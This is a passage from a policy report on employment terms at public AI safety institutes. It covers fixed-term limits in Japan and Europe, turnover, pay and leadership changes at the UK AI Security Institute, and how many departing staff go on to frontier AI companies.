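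The best-known dispute was at RIKEN, Japan's largest natural science institute. About 170 researchers a year had been reaching the end of their terms there, but 380 were due to do so in March 2023. RIKEN (2022) counted 203 of them on time-limited projects under the ten-year exception and 177 in 42 laboratories due to close. RIKEN attributed the departures to the end of projects. The union accused it of trying to avoid permanent contracts and went on strike on 29 March 2023. Japan Press Weekly, the Communist Party's English-language news service, reported the union's estimate that nearly 80% of RIKEN's researchers and clerical workers had fixed-term contracts.

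Evidence from a later court case supports the union's suspicion. The published judgment in *地位確認等請求事件* (Courts of Japan, 2024), a claim about employment status, omits the employer's name, but the description matches RIKEN. From 2017, the plaintiff's contracts capped his total employment at ten years, counted from 1 April 2013, when the new law took effect. He would therefore reach the cap just as he became eligible for a permanent contract.

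A team leader who had joined his institute in 2011 and worked under twelve one-year contracts lost his case for renewal in the Saitama District Court. Japanese law can require an employer to renew a contract if the employee had a reasonable expectation of renewal. The court decided that he had no such expectation, because the job advertisement had mentioned a maximum of ten years and every contract had included some limit. It ruled this way even though his research was part of the institute's seven-year plan and he had won a grant that ran beyond his end date.

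RIKEN had partly relented by then. In September 2022 it decided to abolish its limit on total length of employment, so that people could apply for another project when theirs ended. Anyone who moved to a new project without a break would gain the right to request a permanent contract. RIKEN had 175 research and technical vacancies that month. Its president could also extend someone's employment in exceptional cases. The plaintiff continued his research under this exception, but as a senior researcher on about 717,000 yen a month instead of roughly 1 million, with fewer technicians and a smaller budget.

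Job losses across Japan were smaller than feared. Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Scientists Face Mass Job Loss Crisis* reported a prediction that about 4,500 researchers would become unemployed. The education ministry later surveyed 847 organisations, and JST, Japan's science and technology agency, published a translated account of the results. Of 12,397 people due to pass ten years by April 2023, 80.5% had obtained a permanent contract or the right to request one. At most 1,499 (12%) might have lost their jobs without finding another.

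These figures may be too reassuring. Only 511 people had signed a permanent contract, and the survey would have missed anyone whose employer had let them go a year or two earlier. About half of the organisations had explained the ten-year exception to staff when they signed their contracts. The ministry criticised some of the others for not telling staff that the exception applied to them.

Japanese courts have also had to decide whom the exception covers. General Union's *Tokyo High Court* describes a case won by a part-time lecturer at Senshu University. The courts ruled that someone whose job involves no research is not a researcher, so she could become permanent after five years. The scope of a related exception for university teachers was still the leading topic in *労働判例この1年の争点*, Kanki and Tominaga's (2025) review of the year's employment cases. A safety lab would face the same question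 about engineers who maintain tests but don't design them.

Closing a unit doesn't always justify ending a contract. *大学教員に対する雇止めの適法性* (Nogawa, 2026) discusses a professor whose university closed his research centre after renewing his one-year contract once. The university offered to renew it again on different terms and let him go when he refused. In October 2025 the Tokyo High Court ruled that letting him go was unlawful.

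A right to permanent employment gives managers a reason to let people go just before it takes effect. A lab can avoid a rush of departures by deciding about each person a year or two earlier, based on their work and the post. Abolishing a time limit doesn't by itself give staff security. The Council of Europe abolished its five-year limit for some staff in 2014, but its Administrative Tribunal's *G. v. Secretary General of the Council of Europe* (2026) concerns someone hired in 2010 who was still on a fixed-term contract in 2024, when the Council renewed it again before abolishing the job. RIKEN has kept a limit for trainees, and its *Research Scientist or Postdoctoral Researcher Position (25-597)* (2025) gives postdocs a maximum of five years.

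### What leaving costs staff and their families

A household can lose two incomes when a contract ends. According to the CERN Staff Association's *Different employment termination methods* (2009), the Swiss work permit of an employee's spouse became invalid on the day the employee's contract ended. The family could stay in Switzerland for another three months, like tourists. In Britain, a foreign researcher on a sponsored work visa usually has 60 days to find a new sponsor or leave. A service limit can also expire before a family has lived in the country long enough to settle permanently.

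CERN's staff representatives have blamed temporary contracts for anxiety and health problems, and research on other workers makes this plausible. In a 2002 meta-analysis, Sverke, Hellgren and Näswall found that people who feared losing their jobs tended to have worse health and less commitment to their employer. This is a correlation, and poor health may itself make people worry more about their jobs. A known end date is also less alarming than the threat of sudden dismissal, at least in the early years, but the difference shrinks as the date approaches, especially if the employer might still grant an extension.

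It is harder to measure who never applies. CERN lost some recruits because of poor prospects, though Janelia hired well without offering tenure. People with children, a partner's career to consider or a visa that depends on the job have more to lose, so a time limit probably deters them most. A safety lab could learn more by asking everyone who declines an offer why, and comparing the answers for fixed-term and permanent posts.

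Early notice is the least expensive way to help staff whose contracts are ending. The Council of Europe gave its finance assistants about three months' formal notice, and the European Medicines Agency gave Drakeford eight months. The Japanese team leader learned 17 months in advance that his team would close. Academic jobs often start many months after the application deadline, so three months is too short for a researcher. With longer notice, some people will leave early, but the lab will also have more time to find a successor.

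Financial support after a contract ends matters more for staff of an international organisation, because national unemployment insurance may not cover them. France's employment agency confirmed that Council of Europe officials could not join its scheme. CERN has its own scheme. In 2009 it paid unemployed former staff 70% to 80% of their salary for 60 weeks, counting only the first 8,100 francs of salary, and covered their health insurance for a year. People on limited-duration contracts could also receive a payment of up to five months' basic salary.

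Insurance needs to cover injuries whose effects last beyond the contract. The CERN Staff Association's *A social protection policy that could fizzle out* describes a firefighter whose limited-duration contract expired after an accident at work. By its account, CERN's rules failed to protect him properly.

The benefit of career advice is less certain. *What Works?* (2018), by Card, Kluve and Weber, combined more than 200 evaluations of programmes for unemployed people and found that help with job searches had modest effects. Scientists and engineers with scarce skills may need this help even less, unless they want to stay in public research, where there are few openings. RIKEN planned to go beyond counselling and interview practice by negotiating research funding with a departing researcher's new institution, so that the person could continue their work there. A safety lab could similarly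 pay for a leaver's first year at a university or another government's institute.

Few employers know whether their support works. In the Japanese survey, 1,995 people's contracts had ended for reasons other than reaching retirement age, and the organisations did not know what had happened to 1,398 of them. A lab could ask former staff about their work, income and any period of unemployment six months after they leave and again after two years.

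Treating staff fairly need not be very expensive. In the earlier example of a 200-person lab, about five people a year would reach the nine-year limit. Giving each of them six months' pay would cost 2.5 salaries, a little over 1% of the payroll if everyone earned the same. Also paying this to the 16 fellows who reach their limit each year would raise the cost to about 5%, so the lab might offer fellows a smaller payment and more help finding their next post.

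## Measuring the turnover public AI safety institutes already have

A service limit makes little difference to a lab whose staff already leave quickly, so founders need to know how fast people leave existing institutes. The best documented is the UK AI Security Institute, which has hired many of its technical staff for two years at a time. These terms come mainly from civil service recruitment rules and don't seem to be a deliberate attempt to create turnover. The institute's recent advertisements suggest that it worries more about people leaving too soon than staying too long.

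### Why the UK institute hires for two years

In August 2024 the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, was recruiting research scientists on temporary appointments, loans or secondments of 12 to 24 months. Civil servants could come only on loan from their own departments, and staff of certain other public bodies only on secondment, so both groups, unlike other recruits, would have jobs to return to. Its advertisement for a software interface designer, *UX Engineer*, listed the same range of terms.

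British government departments normally have to fill posts through fair and open competition, but a regulator, the Civil Service Commission, can allow exceptions. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that the institute asked for exceptions because it wanted to hire some of the most sought-after people in AI, who expect to start work about a week after applying. The Commission and the institute tried out "class approvals", which let the institute make a small number of appointments of an agreed type without seeking permission for each person. In return, the institute had to hold technical and behavioural interviews with candidates and report whom it hired. The Commission was satisfied enough to raise the number of exceptions and offer the same arrangement to other organisations.

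Appointments made without open competition have an end date. Under the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*, a department needs specific approval to make such an appointment for longer than two years, or to make a second one for the same person within 12 months of the first. At senior level, it also needs approval for an extension. The Commission can refuse or agree to a shorter term. The two-year threshold probably explains why 24-month terms are so common at the institute.

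The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists the best-paid people whom departments hired this way. It records 15 at the institute between April and October 2025, all on 24-month temporary appointments. They included the heads of testing and alignment, several software and research engineers, and the chief information security officer. The institute will lose all 15 in or around 2027 unless it extends their appointments or finds them other posts.

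The institute gave its security chief the same 24-month term as a research engineer, even though protecting unreleased models is about the clearest case for a permanent post.

The government's stated reasons for short terms also differ from EMBL's. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was the institute's parent department, explains in its *Response* to a question about exceptional appointments that the institute needed skills the civil service didn't have. Neither DSIT nor the Commission mentions training people for other employers or making room for new ideas.

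More recent advertisements specify a minimum stay instead of a maximum. The minimum was 12 months in the AI Security Institute's *Research Director* (2025) and 24 months in its undated *Cyber Security researcher*. One job board listed another of the institute's posts, *Research Scientist*, as permanent, though that label may be the board's own. In June 2026 the institute advertised its two top jobs with an expected minimum stay of three years in *Director AISI* and one year in *Chief Research Officer*. Neither expectation is part of the contract.

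| Post | Year | Contract or expected stay | Advertised pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research scientist | 2024 | Temporary, loan or secondment, 12 to 24 months | £85,000–£135,000 |
| UX engineer | 2024 | Fixed-term, loan or secondment, 12 to 24 months | £85,000–£115,000 |
| Research director | 2025 | At least 12 months, secondment possible | £105,000–£145,000, or more |
| Director | 2026 | At least 3 years expected | £100,000–£162,500 |
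| Chief research officer | 2026 | At least 1 year expected | £230,000–£240,000 |

### Headcounts without a leaving rate

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article from the spring carried by The Star, puts the AI Security Institute's staff at roughly 100. In its June advertisement for a director, the institute gave a total of about 200, including more than 100 technical staff. The article's figure probably covers only the technical staff.

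None of the institute's advertisements or careers pages gives a turnover rate, and it is hard to work one out from the headcounts. The institute had a "100-person technical team" in August 2025 and "over 100 technical staff" ten months later, and it reported at least seven new senior appointments in between. The headcounts are too rough to show whether these recruits replaced people who had left or enlarged the team, since "over 100" could mean 130.

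ARIA publishes a turnover rate in its annual report, though it has fewer than half as many people as the AI Security Institute. The institute could do the same, and the rate would be more useful if it separated people who resigned, people whose appointments expired, people who returned from a loan or secondment to their own employer, and people who moved to another post inside the institute. The last group shouldn't count as leavers. Until the institute publishes these numbers, founders of another lab could request them under freedom of information law or persuade an MP to put the question to a minister. They may need records from two departments, because the government has scrapped DSIT and the institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office.

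### The leaders who left

The AI Security Institute once listed five leaders in its introduction: Adam Beaumont, the interim director; Jade Leung, the chief technology officer; Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist; Chris Summerfield, a research director; and Ian Hogarth, the chair. In 2026, Beaumont, Leung and Irving gave up their full-time roles or announced that they would.

Irving came from Google DeepMind and started work in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he gave two main reasons for the move. He thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, so governments needed to understand the risks and help companies coordinate. He also thought he would have more influence at the institute, because very few senior researchers did technical work close to policy. The move was also a relief, because safety work inside a company also speeds up AI, which had made him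 uneasy even though he believed the benefits often outweighed this.

About two years later, in *Reflections on AISI*, Irving called the job his favourite so far and announced that he was leaving for family reasons. He was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area to start an alignment research nonprofit, and would continue to advise the institute.

At first he spent about 80% of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and 20% on broader advice. By the end, he spent 80% on broad advice to most of the institute's research teams and 20% on alignment. He founded a safety case team, which the institute later split into several. When he left DeepMind, he assumed that most of the work he cared about needed a company's access to models, an assumption he now calls "a bad take".

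Irving doesn't complain about pay, workload or bureaucracy. He thinks friction with the rest of government has eased because officials give more freedom to people who produce results. However, he wrote the piece partly to recruit his successor, so he may have left out the job's drawbacks. The piece is better evidence of how long a senior person takes to become broadly useful. Irving took roughly the length of a standard appointment to move into wide-ranging advice, even though he arrived with years of experience leading teams at OpenAI and DeepMind.

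The AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, still quotes Irving praising the institute, alongside the Oxford professor Yarin Gal. It describes Gal as a former research director but gives no date or reason for his departure.

Leung's change of role followed in September. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that, because of personal circumstances, she would step back from two full-time jobs as chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She would become the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

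Beaumont was an interim director, and he returned to GCHQ, the intelligence agency. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reports that Henry de Zoete replaced him and that Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer. De Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and government adviser, had helped set up the institute, and Burnikell came from DSIT, so both probably knew the organisation well when they arrived. They were in post by 30 November, when the institute published its two directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

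Of these departures, only Beaumont's looks planned from the start. Irving and Leung gave family or personal reasons, which may be the whole explanation, although people seldom criticise an employer they still advise. Politics could have played some part, though there is no public evidence that it caused anyone to leave. Britain got a new prime minister between May and September 2026, and that change is more likely to affect an adviser to the prime minister than a researcher.

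The institute lost more technical experience than it gained in these changes. Leung had led a governance team at OpenAI and Irving had led research teams at two companies, whereas de Zoete and Burnikell know government better than AI research. The chief research officer was meant to provide scientific leadership, and the job's advertised salary was nearly 60% above the £145,000 that the institute usually pays its most senior technical staff. The government still expected the officer to stay only one year, which suggests that it had little hope of keeping a leading scientist for longer.

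### Pay and the "tour of duty"

The AI Security Institute adds a "technical talent allowance" to base salaries so that it can pay technical staff more than ordinary civil servants. Its summer 2026 advertisement, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, lists a base salary of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395 at the highest level, for a total of £145,000. Staff can spend the allowance as they like, but the employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base salary. The contribution is therefore about £21,600 a year, compared with £42,000 if it applied to the full amount.

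The institute's pay scale has barely changed. In August 2024, level 4 started at £85,000 and level 6 ended at £135,000, and both figures were the same two years later because the institute had cut the allowance by exactly as much as it raised base salaries. Staff can still get a rise through promotion, and their pension contributions have grown with the base salary. But the pay of someone who stayed at the same point on the scale would have fallen after inflation, while demand for their skills was growing.

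The people who join have already accepted low pay. According to The Star, many of them turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies for what some called a government "tour of duty". Low pay may therefore do more to stop people from applying than to make them resign, at least at first. The phrase also suggests that some recruits already plan to leave after a set time. Someone who plans to stay for two or three years will leave then, whether the lab's official limit is five years or nine.

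Joining costs some people much more than the difference in salary. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest after joining the institute. Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion by spring 2026.

### Stress and slow hiring

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported on the psychological strain of AI safety work. According to a Korean newspaper's summary, *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?") by 이 (2026), several employees of the AI Security Institute had taken leave or received professional counselling because of mental health difficulties. Four people familiar with the situation blamed intensive testing before the release of new models and how fast AI was spreading and improving.

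This is a serious warning but weak evidence about turnover. The sources are anonymous, "several" is a small part of 200, and people who take leave often come back. The explanation is plausible, because the institute has to work to the companies' timetables. In April 2026 it published its findings on Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, six days after the company announced the model.

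A service limit would not protect people from this kind of strain, which can build up in months. It could worsen it, since experienced testers would have to train more newcomers between releases. More testers, rest after each major test and longer access before a release would address the problem more directly. The institute can arrange the first two itself but needs the companies' agreement for longer access.

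Hiring is another constraint: the New York Times article calls recruitment a challenge, and the institute's procedures help explain why. Candidates for the biology post had to complete six stages, from a written application to an interview with senior leaders. Those stages are hard to fit into the one week that AI specialists expect, even with the Commission's class approvals.

Security vetting takes longer still and excludes many people. The institute can generally hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles, but its biologist would need the government's Developed Vetting, which typically requires about ten years' residence in Britain. The biologist would also need hands-on experience with biological AI models, strong programming skills and enough knowledge of biology to judge whether a result was realistic. Few people have that combination of skills, and the residence requirement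 reduces the number further.

Some departures therefore disrupt an institute much more than others. An institute can replace a general software engineer from almost anywhere, but when a vetted biologist leaves, the post could stay empty for many months. An institute-wide turnover rate would not show this difference, so founders should also ask how long each kind of post stays empty.

### The other institutes are too young to have tested a limit

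The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is much smaller than the British institute. The Star gives its 2026 budget as about $10 million, while the British government has backed its institute with £360 million (about $480 million), though not all for one year. At the British institute's top technical salary of about $195,000, the American budget would pay roughly 50 people if none of it went to pensions, offices or computers. Five resignations would then remove a tenth of the staff.

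The US institute is also more obviously exposed to politics. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, within weeks of a change of president, and the new administration later changed the institute's name and mission. A service limit does not protect against this, nor does an indefinite contract if a government cuts the budget.

Some staff at the European AI Office are subject to the European Commission's six-year limit for certain contract agents. If 15% of these agents resigned each year, 41% would reach the limit and about a quarter of the group would leave each year. But the office opened in 2024, so nobody who joined from outside the Commission can reach six years before 2030. Japan's AI Safety Institute also opened in 2024. Under the country's ten-year rule, any researchers it employs directly on fixed-term contracts would not gain the right to a permanent contract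 until 2034.

Even the British institute is only about three years old, so no public AI safety lab has yet lost people to a five-year limit, let alone a nine-year one. Evidence about long limits therefore has to come from older organisations such as EMBL and CERN.

### What a limit would add to two-year appointments

The share of people the UK institute keeps when their two-year terms end probably matters more than any service limit would. The formulas for a staff of constant size can show how much.

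Suppose that all 100 or so technical staff are on two-year appointments and that 15% resign each year, the same illustrative rate as before. An average recruit then works 1.73 years of each two-year term, and 74% of recruits reach the end of it. Call the share of these people whom the institute keeps for another two years s. The chance that a recruit goes on to another term is 0.74s, so the mean stay is 1.73/(1−0.74s) years. If the institute keeps 80%, people stay for 4.2 years on average and 24% of the staff leave each year. Adding a service limit cuts off the longest stays:

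| Share kept after each two-year term | No service limit | Nine-year limit | Five-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15% leave each year | 20% | 28% |
| 80% | 24% | 26% | 32% |
| 50% | 36% | 37% | 40% |
| None | 58% | 58% | 58% |

If the institute keeps half of the people who finish a term, a nine-year limit adds less than one percentage point to the leaving rate, because only about 2% of recruits would last nine years. Keeping 80% instead of half would have a much larger effect, reducing the leaving rate from 36% to 24%.

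The same calculation separates resignations from departures caused by the contracts. If the institute keeps 80% of staff when their terms end, about 15 of the 24 people who leave each year resign and nine leave because it doesn't extend their appointments. If it keeps half, 15 resign and 21 leave at the end of a term, so the recruitment rules cause more departures than pay, stress, politics and family reasons combined. The true numbers depend on how many staff are on two-year terms and how many of them the institute keeps.

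The institute will soon have to make some of these decisions for legal reasons. Someone who joined on a two-year appointment in 2024 and got a second one will reach Britain's four-year threshold for permanent employment in 2028. If managers put off the decision until then, they may let good people go just to avoid employing them permanently, as some Japanese institutes did.

A new lab with similar recruitment rules could appoint someone quickly for two years, then hold an open competition for an indefinite contract during the second year if the post needs continuity. The security chief and the vetted biologist should be among the first who can compete for one. For everyone else, the lab should decide on an extension at least six months before the end date, so that people don't accept another job because they haven't heard. If more than a fifth of the staff still leave each year, the lab already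 has plenty of turnover, and a nine-year limit would mostly remove the few people who remember its early work.

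## Estimating how much training ends up benefiting frontier companies

The public loses less from turnover if the people who leave keep working for the public. About four fifths of the people who leave EMBL join the workforce of its member states, where universities and institutes already employ many biologists. Far fewer universities and institutes employ AI safety researchers, and frontier companies can usually outbid those that do.

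### Where safety specialists can work

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that organisations that focus on AI safety or contribute significantly to it had the equivalent of about 600 full-time technical posts and 500 non-technical ones in 2025, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. According to EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, 68 organisations share the technical posts, an average of fewer than nine each. The UK AI Security Institute is much larger, with more than 100 technical staff.

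These totals are probably too low. One reader of the 2025 analysis objected that it missed dozens of organisations that do some safety work. The EA Crux Project also cites an estimate by 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that several thousand people work on major AI risks, counting researchers at universities and the large companies. If both estimates are roughly right, the narrower count leaves out perhaps two thousand people at universities and companies. It isn't clear how many of them work at companies.

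The narrower count still gives a rough idea of how many leavers could find jobs in the field. It implies about 100 new technical posts a year between 2022 and 2025. If 15% of the 600 people in existing posts also leave each year, employers have about 190 technical vacancies to fill. The 200-person lab in the earlier examples loses 51 people a year, who would need more than a quarter of those vacancies if they all did technical work. Some of the vacancies would be at frontier companies.

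Someone who left a safety institute for other public research would often take a pay cut. The Alan Turing Institute offered about £45,000 to £51,000 for a software specialist, roughly half of what the AI Security Institute pays many of its technical staff.

The best evidence on the wider pay gap is American. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, used tax and employment records to compare AI researchers in universities with those elsewhere. The averages below cover 2011 to 2021, the top 1% figures are for 2021, and all are in 2015 dollars:

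| Employer | Average, women | Average, men | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| US universities | $77,000 | $93,000 | $392,000 |
| Other US employers | $113,000 | $158,000 | $1.94 million |

The university averages include some PhD students, which lowers them. But the pay gap at the top is far wider than the gap in the middle, and it has grown fivefold since 2001. The AI Security Institute's maximum of £145,000 for most technical staff is worth roughly $140,000 in 2015 prices, which is within the range of ordinary American industry pay before the recent boom but far below what the most sought-after researchers can earn.

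### Research on where AI researchers move

The large studies of AI careers follow academics and company staff, so they give only indirect evidence about public labs. Akcigit and colleagues matched people who had published AI papers to confidential US Census records to follow 42,000 of them from 2001 to 2021, even after they stopped publishing. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Through the 2010s and into the early 2020s, the share of academics who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4%, and it reached 6.6% among those under 40. These rates are well below the 15% resignation rate in the earlier examples.

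Akcigit and colleagues define industry as every employer outside higher education, so a move from a university to a nonprofit lab could count as a move to industry. Among younger researchers, the increase after 2017 came from moves to firms more than 20 years old with more than 1,000 employees. OpenAI and Anthropic are too young to be in that group, and the data end before their fastest growth.

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) matched 150,000 computer science authors to their profiles on a professional network. Between 2005 and 2020, the share of PhD graduates working in academia three years after graduating fell from about 61% to 47%. The share at six big technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft) rose from 5% to 11%.

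Miserocchi and colleagues also tested whether publishing makes people more likely to join these companies. They used data from ICLR, a leading AI conference that publishes referees' scores for both accepted and rejected papers. Among about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020, they compared accepted authors with rejected authors who had similar scores, backgrounds and careers. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by 3 percentage points after a year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was largest for students and postdocs.

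A safety lab probably has to let its fellows publish to attract them, but this will also help companies identify the best fellows. Publishing can lead to public-sector jobs too. For female students, having a paper accepted increased the chance of getting a tenure-track university job but not of joining a top company.

More recent figures suggest that the shift towards industry has levelled off. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) reports that 63% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2024, 32% into academia and less than 5% into government. The number of new PhDs had risen by 22% in two years, and academia accounted for all of the increase.

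People who join companies don't necessarily join frontier companies. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps moves between firms using about 535 million employment records. In 2022, the 10% of firms that attracted the most AI workers took 73% of them, up from 56% in 2010. The most central firms in the United States network were Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. In Europe they were the consultancies Accenture and Capgemini, followed by Airbus, Siemens and Volkswagen. A European lab might therefore lose many people to employers whose models it would never test. However, the study left out moves between firms with headquarters in different regions, so someone who left a British company for Google's London office would not appear in its data.

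Evidence on departures from government is thinner. According to AllMind AI's summary of an analysis by the journal *Science*, 10,109 people with doctorates in science, technology or health left the US government in 2025, or 14% of such staff. Most resigned or retired. The count does not show where they went, and few would have been AI specialists.

### Known moves into and out of the institutes

Public announcements and biographies give a few individual cases from the British and American institutes:

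| Direction | Person | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Into an institute | Jade Leung | From OpenAI to the UK institute, 2023 |
| | Geoffrey Irving | From Google DeepMind to the UK institute, 2024 |
| | Asa Cooper Stickland | From New York University to the UK institute |
| | Alexandra Souly | From university study, and an earlier job at Microsoft, to the UK institute |
| Out of an institute | Elizabeth Kelly | From the US institute to Anthropic, 2025 |
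| | Adam Beaumont | From the UK institute back to GCHQ, 2026 |
| | Geoffrey Irving | From the UK institute to a new nonprofit, 2026 |
| | Jade Leung | From full-time UK posts to part-time government roles and a Stanford fellowship, 2026 |
| Both at once | Paul Christiano | US institute and the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| | Alex Remedios | UK institute and an Anthropic fellowship |
| | Xander Davies | UK institute and a PhD at Oxford |

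Two of the four people who joined the UK institute came directly from frontier companies. One of them, Jade Leung, took a big pay cut to do so, according to TIME's *Jade Leung*. The other two had more academic backgrounds, according to *Asa Cooper Stickland* and *Alexandra Souly (Alex)*, their biographies from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers.

Only one of the four departures was to a frontier company, but four people are too few to support a percentage. Some cases are also hard to classify. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, appointed Christiano to its board and its safety committee, so he will supervise the company rather than build its models. Its announcement describes his post at the US institute in the present tense, so he may still hold it. Remedios splits time between working at the UK institute and studying how to control Claude Code, Anthropic's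 coding tool.

The tally leaves out most of the people who matter for a staffing policy. Governments announce the departure of a chief technology officer, but an engineer who leaves after two years may only update an online profile. Biographies of current staff list their earlier jobs, so they don't show where people go after leaving.

A founder could get much better figures by copying the method Lu and colleagues used for EMBL's students. Anyone can list an institute's published authors and search for their current employers. This would miss people who didn't publish, including many engineers and most security staff, but the institute could fill those gaps from its own records.

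### The cost of training people for companies

Suppose that 40% of the 51 people who leave the 200-person lab each year join frontier companies. Suppose also that each took half a year to train and that employing someone costs £150,000 a year. These are illustrative figures, and the 40% in particular is a guess. The calculation is:

1. About 20 people a year join companies (51 × 0.4 = 20.4).
2. Each cost £75,000 to train (£150,000 × 0.5).
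3. The unrecovered training cost is about £1.5 million a year (20.4 × £75,000).
4. The payroll is £30 million (200 × £150,000), so the cost is about 5% of it.

The result depends heavily on how long training takes. If each person needed two years, the cost would rise to £6.1 million, or 20% of the payroll. The service limits account for less than half of the total, because only 21 of the 51 leavers go when they reach a limit. If those 21 are as likely as the others to join companies, the limits add about £630,000 a year.

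Calling the whole sum unrecovered also understates what the lab gains. The average person in the example stays almost four years, so the lab gets more than three years of work from them after training. A private employer would usually consider that a reasonable return.

But the calculation omits the biggest losses. Someone who leaves after nine years takes far more expertise than half a year of training provided. The lab also loses work while the post is empty. If replacing each of the 20 people took four months, the lab would lose nearly seven person-years of work annually, though it would save their salaries for those months. Experienced colleagues would then have to train the newcomers.

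The public may also lose access to the leaver's future discoveries. Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who moved to industry with similar academics who moved between universities. Three years later, those in industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers and obtaining several times as many patents. Miserocchi and colleagues found a 57% fall in publications after five years, relative to researchers who took tenure-track jobs. The two results are close despite coming from different data, but companies may have picked people whose publishing would have slowed anyway. The drop would be smaller for a tester whose work at the public lab was already secret.

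The most serious possible harm is that someone who leaves speeds up the development of more capable models. Nobody can credibly estimate the size of this harm, and it could outweigh everything else. Whether it happens depends on the person's new job.

### Safety posts and capabilities posts

Frontier companies have both safety posts, meant mainly to find or reduce the dangers of models, and capabilities posts, meant mainly to make models more powerful or useful. Recording only a leaver's new employer would treat these very different outcomes as the same.

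Higher-paid jobs aren't always in capabilities work. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its head of preparedness, a safety job that had drawn attention for its unusually high pay. A tester could leave a public lab for a much bigger salary and stay in the same field.

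Other jobs are hard to classify. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes moving from a nonprofit funder to a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. Such work could make a model both safer and more attractive to customers. A lab should therefore allow "mixed" as an answer in its follow-up survey. It should also repeat the question after two years, because companies can reassign people when their priorities change.

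A researcher who leaves for a company and stays in safety may work on a narrower set of problems. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving argues that company safety teams tend to pursue a limited range of strategies, partly because of groupthink and partly because they favour research that needs a company's access to its own models. If Irving is right, moving a researcher from a public lab to a company can reduce the variety of safety research even if the number of safety researchers stays the same. Irving has worked in both settings, but was about to start an independent research organisation and so may have had an interest in this argument.

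### Where the same people would have worked

The objection that taxpayers train staff for companies holds only if the people who leave the lab would not otherwise have worked at those companies. For Leung and Irving, the obvious alternative was to stay at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, respectively. If they had later returned, the public would have gained a few years of their work and the companies would only have got back people they had already trained.

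For new graduates, the estimated effect depends on which comparison is fairest. About 63% of new AI PhDs in North America go into industry. At that rate, 32 of the lab's 51 leavers would have been in companies without the lab, compared with 20 in the example, so the lab would have reduced the flow to industry. But only 11% of computer science PhD graduates were at the six big technology companies in 2020. At that rate, fewer than six of the 51 would have been there, and the lab would have sent about 15 extra people to large companies.

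Neither benchmark fits well. The 63% includes banks, car makers and start-ups, while the 11% leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic. People who apply to a safety lab also differ from the average graduate. Some would refuse to work for a frontier company until the lab had introduced them to its staff, and others already had an offer from one when they applied.

The lab can find out more by asking recruits what other offers they had and what they would have done without the job. It should ask when they join, since people who have already left for a company may say they would have gone there anyway. It could also follow good candidates who narrowly missed a post, as Miserocchi and colleagues did with rejected authors. If half of the lab's former staff are at frontier companies five years later, compared with a third of those candidates, the lab has probably increased the flow of researchers to those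 companies.

### Changing where leavers go

Matching company pay would be a poor way to save on training. Akcigit and colleagues found that academics who moved to industry earned 63% more than similar people who moved between universities. Raising everyone's pay by 63% would cost the 200-person lab about £19 million a year, more than twelve times the training cost it was meant to avoid. Large rises make sense only for a few posts where a departure would do serious harm.

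Rehiring former staff is much cheaper. About 70% of the academics who moved to industry stayed there for the next five years, so about 30% did not. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that top researchers also keep moving between the leading companies, despite enormous pay and computing resources. A lab could keep in touch with former staff and offer them a higher-grade post and help with moving costs. They would need less training than other recruits and would know how companies currently work. In Britain, the rules on hiring without open competition could delay their return.

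Joint appointments let people keep a place in public research while they work at the lab. According to MATS's *Xander Davies*, Davies leads the AI Security Institute's red-teaming group, which attacks models' safeguards, while studying for a PhD at Oxford. Leung's part-time fellowship at Stanford is a similar arrangement. A joint post with a university gives a researcher somewhere to go when the lab contract ends, and the lab may still keep a day or two of their time each week.

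Such arrangements are riskier with a company. The share of American AI academics with more than one job has risen from 9.9% to 11.5%, and more of their income now comes from industry. A university can tolerate this, but a public lab can't let someone evaluate a model while its developer pays part of their salary.

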